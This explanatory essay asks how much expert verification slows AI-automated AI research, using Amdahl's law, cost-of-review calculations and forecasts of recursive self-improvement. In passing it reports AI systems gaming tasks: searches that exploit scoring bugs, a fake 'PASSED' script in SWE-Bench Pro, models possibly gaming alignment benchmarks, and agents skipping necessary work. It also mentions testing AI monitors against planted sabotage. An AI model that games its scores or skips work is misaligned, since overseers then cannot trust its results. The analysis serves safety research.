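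Other tasks, such as designing new AI evaluations, have no such score. METR also asked models to do this, and its staff found none of the resulting evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A program can confirm that an evaluation runs, but not that METR would learn anything from it.

*Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, lists five conditions for easy verification: the answer is objectively right or wrong, a check takes seconds, a computer can check many answers at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and the score ranks answers from better to worse.

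The fine-tuning script comes close to meeting all five conditions. Training loss is also objective, but getting the result for a large model can take weeks of training. The choice of a research direction meets almost none of the conditions, because experts disagree about which direction is best and may need a year to find out who was right.

### How much a slow step costs

Let s be the share of a project's original time that stays at human speed, and k the factor by which AI speeds up the rest. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

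1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If expert verdicts took 5% of the original time and AI does everything else 100 times faster, the speed-up is

1 / (0.05 + 0.95/100) ≈ 17,

not 100. A project that used to take 100 days now takes about six, and for five of those it is waiting for experts. Faster AI would barely help, because the speed-up can never exceed 1/s, or 20. Halving the experts' share of the time would raise it to 29.

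Experts are not the only slow step, though. Suppose experiments took another 35% of the original time and the laboratory has only enough computing power to run them twice as fast. The speed-up is then

1 / (0.05 + 0.35/2 + 0.60/100) ≈ 4.3.

Removing the expert verdicts would raise this only to 5.5. In a laboratory short of computing power, expert grading therefore matters much less than the first calculation suggests.

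Nobody seems to have measured what share of a laboratory's research runs on automatic scores, but the formula gives a loose upper limit on the share that stays at human speed. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the 1.9-fold acceleration it estimated at Anthropic. From this, the forecasting group AI Futures Project derives a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). A process can become 1.7 times faster only if less than 1/1.7, or 59%, of the original time stays at human speed. Expert verdicts take up only part of that time. The calculation also treats the growth of benchmark scores as the speed of a research project, which is only roughly right.

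### When research does not have to wait

The formula applies if the AI system stops until the verdict arrives. It could instead start the next project and build on the result as if an expert had already approved it. If a verdict takes w days and experts approve a share p of the results, the average delay falls from w to

(1 − p) × w,

because the system loses those days only when an expert rejects the result. With a five-day wait and 90% approval, the average delay is half a day. In the 100-day example, the time per project falls from 5.95 days to 1.45, and the speed-up rises from 17 to about 69. If experts approve only 30% of the results, the average delay is still 3.5 days, and the laboratory also pays for a lot of computing that it throws away.

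A laboratory can also have experts grade only a sample. If projects wait for a verdict on only one result in ten, the average delay is again half a day. Sampling may be unavoidable when many AI agents work at once. If experts have a total of 1,000 hours a week and each verdict takes five hours, they can grade 200 results a week. If the agents produce 2,000 a week, nine out of ten go ungraded, even if delays are acceptable.

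Grading a random sample shows roughly how common errors are, but catches few of them. If 2% of 1,000 results are wrong and experts grade 100, they will find about two of the 20 errors. Finding two errors in 100 results is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from 0.2% to 7%.

Some grading doesn't delay a project because it finishes before other work that is already running. For example, while a three-day training run is in progress, an expert can check whether the planned comparison is fair.

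Finally, the formula assumes that the laboratory keeps doing the same mix of work. If AI speeds up automatically scored projects far more than others, the laboratory will probably choose more of them. Its models may then improve faster than the formula predicts, but questions that cannot be scored automatically will get less attention.

### A lasting limit, a passing one, or a choice

The case for a lasting limit starts from Wei's "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei predicts that AI will eventually master every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. AI should therefore improve more slowly at tasks that can't be checked quickly. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, a summary of expert interviews by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that such tasks are hard to check because the effects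 of a strategic decision may take years to appear and be difficult to trace back to it, and because some decisions depend on taste or intuition, which people rate differently.

But Wei's argument does not imply that the limit is permanent. People can make a task easier to verify by preparing an answer key or tests in advance, so fewer tasks may need experts over time. It is less clear how anyone would prepare an answer key for a question like which research direction will be best over the next two years.

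Lifland and colleagues expect models to acquire this kind of judgment themselves. In one forecast, they extend the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing promising experiments, and predict a "superhuman AI researcher" in July or September 2027, depending on how the calculation treats uncertainty. By this they mean, roughly, AI working alone that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

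If they are right, expert verdicts on research directions could soon be worth little. But their definition compares AI working alone with people working alone. AI with human reviewers could still do better than either, as happened in *DeepFact* when specialists judged an AI checker's objections. A company would then have to decide whether the improvement was worth the delay.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed how fast such research could go in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Kokotajlo expects many of current AI's limitations to disappear quickly once AI has automated research. Erdil puts the chance of a "software-only singularity" in the next three years at 10 to 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. In this scenario, progress is very rapid because AI keeps finding better ways to use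 a fixed amount of computing power.

Erdil's reason is that there is too little evidence that this feedback would continue for long. That objection would still hold if models could grade research perfectly, because better grading doesn't guarantee that there are enough improvements left to find. Expert grading could be a minor limit even if Erdil is right that progress will be slower.

Another possibility is that experts will stay only where people choose to keep them. The economic pressure that *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes may lead a laboratory to drop expert review while experts are still better judges than its models. The laboratory might also keep the review after its models become better judges, because a law, a customer or its own policy requires a person to approve the result.

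Anthropic continued its research while METR assessed the company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for over eleven weeks, or roughly 1,100 hours, and interviewed about 15 employees (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Anthropic provided the access and kept the right to redact the findings.

### Does skill at checkable tasks carry over?

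The evidence is mixed on whether training on mathematics and code also makes models better at judging research. If it does, the need for experts should fade without anyone having to devise a way to score good judgment.

In METR's November tests, models failed to design useful evaluations and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Meanwhile, the length of the tasks that models can complete has continued to grow exponentially.

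Another test looks at whether AI agents can find good ideas, separately from whether experts are available to grade them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, in which Epoch AI had agents look for a new training method as good as one in a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The human method has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes, and the agents' best attempts achieved 15% of its gains, despite using thousands of dollars of computing time. The gain from a new method can be measured, so a shortage of expert graders is unlikely to explain the result. The agents seem to have lacked a good enough idea or the judgment to pursue it. However, the early results cover only one human innovation, and the agents might do better on another.

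The best evidence that models are learning to judge comes from economics. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how many errors AI checkers find in studies of government policies. Early reasoning models found about 30%. By February 2026 the best models found about 83%, and in July a model found 99%, about eighteen months after the first result. The price of finding half the errors fell roughly 90-fold in a year.

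Such a checker could take over part of the analysis step in AI research. But the 99% figure applies only to the part of the test with single errors, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured false alarms with an earlier model. Finding a defect is also easier than deciding whether a study was worth doing.

A low score on today's judgment tasks shows that models are behind, but not whether they are catching up. Suppose their judgment trails their coding by 18 months and improves at the same rate. Expert grading of each kind of work would then become unnecessary 18 months after AI learned the matching technical skill. If the gap is widening, expert grading will delay a growing share of the work. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to give the same tasks to several generations of models. If no model gives a useful answer, the test can't show whether the newest one came closer.

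*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human help, less than a year away. This suggests that expert grading is not yet slowing Anthropic much. But Lorica notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Expert grading is least likely to cause delays on those tasks, so the data could miss a bottleneck in work that can't be scored automatically.

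### When a score is a poor stand-in

An automatic score removes the wait for experts, but its flaws become more dangerous as research speeds up. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 happens to exploit a bug in the scoring program and gets a perfect score. A human team that tries ten ideas has about a 1% chance of hitting the bug. An AI system that tries 10,000 will almost certainly hit it. Because the system keeps the idea with the highest score, it will then choose the exploit over every real improvement.

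Something like this can happen even in a careful benchmark, as the fake "PASSED" script in SWE-Bench Pro showed.

A score can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. For example, a search that minimized loss alone would have selected GPT-4.5 over o3, even though o3 is more capable.

Experts can catch many such failures without grading every attempt. If a search tries 10,000 ideas and an expert spends five hours checking whether the top-scoring one deserves its score, that is less than two seconds of expert time per idea. If the score is undeserved, someone fixes the scoring program and runs the search again. This works well for an obvious exploit, but less well if the scoring slightly favors the wrong kind of idea throughout the search, because every candidate the expert sees may look reasonable.

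### The price of waiting and of skipping

Waiting makes sense when the expected damage from an undetected error is greater than the cost of the delay. Suppose a laboratory wants to use a new training method in a $20 million run. There is a 5% chance of a flaw that would ruin the run, an expert would catch two thirds of such flaws, and waiting for the verdict costs $500,000. The check saves an average of

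0.05 × 0.67 × $20 million ≈ $670,000,

so it is worth the wait. For a $1 million run, the same check would save only about $33,000, and the laboratory should go ahead without it.

Small errors can still build up if every project is too cheap to check. Suppose each change to a training process has a 2% chance of doing hidden harm. After 50 unchecked changes, the chance that at least one is harmful is

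1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

If research becomes ten times faster, the laboratory reaches that point in a tenth of the time.

How much this matters depends on whether a program can detect the harm later. If a test can show that the final model is worse, engineers can rerun it on the version halfway through the 50 changes, then keep halving the range that contains the fault. They can find a single faulty change in about six tests. If no test reveals the harm, someone has to suspect it and then read through the changes. Skipping expert review is therefore much less risky for a change that might slow a model down than for one that might make it deceptive.

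### Safety research

That difference is one reason to think that safety research depends more on expert judgment than capabilities research does. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether models behave as intended, but it is hard to tell whether a high score means that a model is safe or that training taught it to game the benchmark.

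Outside experts have found weaknesses in safety arguments that a program would probably have missed. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 and did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey about how staff used a model. METR objected to the sample size and to the questions' wording and level of detail, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are known to be hard to get. A program could have confirmed the survey's percentages, but someone had to recognize that they were weak evidence about risk.

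Expert verdicts on safety can also take a long time. On 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. By then, 113 days had passed since 15 July, and Anthropic had published safety assessments of two newer models. If the company was improving its models at twice the earlier rate, the progress made in those 113 days would have taken more than seven months at the old rate.

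Anthropic continued its research while waiting for the review, so the review came too late to influence what the company did with the July models in the first sixteen weeks. Fast provisional reviews followed by slower full ones would reduce this problem, though a provisional review is more likely to miss something.

Attempts to automate safety research also provide some evidence. *ESNI Tasks Unlock AI's Iterative Superpowers*, a summary of another author's observations, reports that AI systems made bad judgment calls and skipped necessary work, although persistent effort made up for part of this. It describes similar problems in capability research. On one task that people had already optimized well, AI made only as much progress as an expert would in a few days to a week, partly because its ideas were poor and it chose experiments badly.

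So the two fields differ in degree, and some safety research has good automatic scores. For example, researchers can plant sabotage in a set of programs and count how much of it an AI monitor catches. No expert has to grade each alarm, because the researchers know where the sabotage is. They still have to judge whether the planted sabotage resembles what a capable, deceptive system would do, but they can do that before the experiments start.

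Even a moderate difference in the share of time that capability and safety research spend on expert grading could matter once AI does most of the work. Suppose expert verdicts take 5% of the original time in capability research and 20% in safety research, and AI speeds up everything else 100 times. Capability research becomes about 17 times faster and safety research about five times faster. These shares are invented, but any similar gap would leave safety researchers with less time to study each generation of models. A laboratory could narrow the gap by giving safety projects priority access to its experts, or by delaying the next large training run until experts have graded the safety research.
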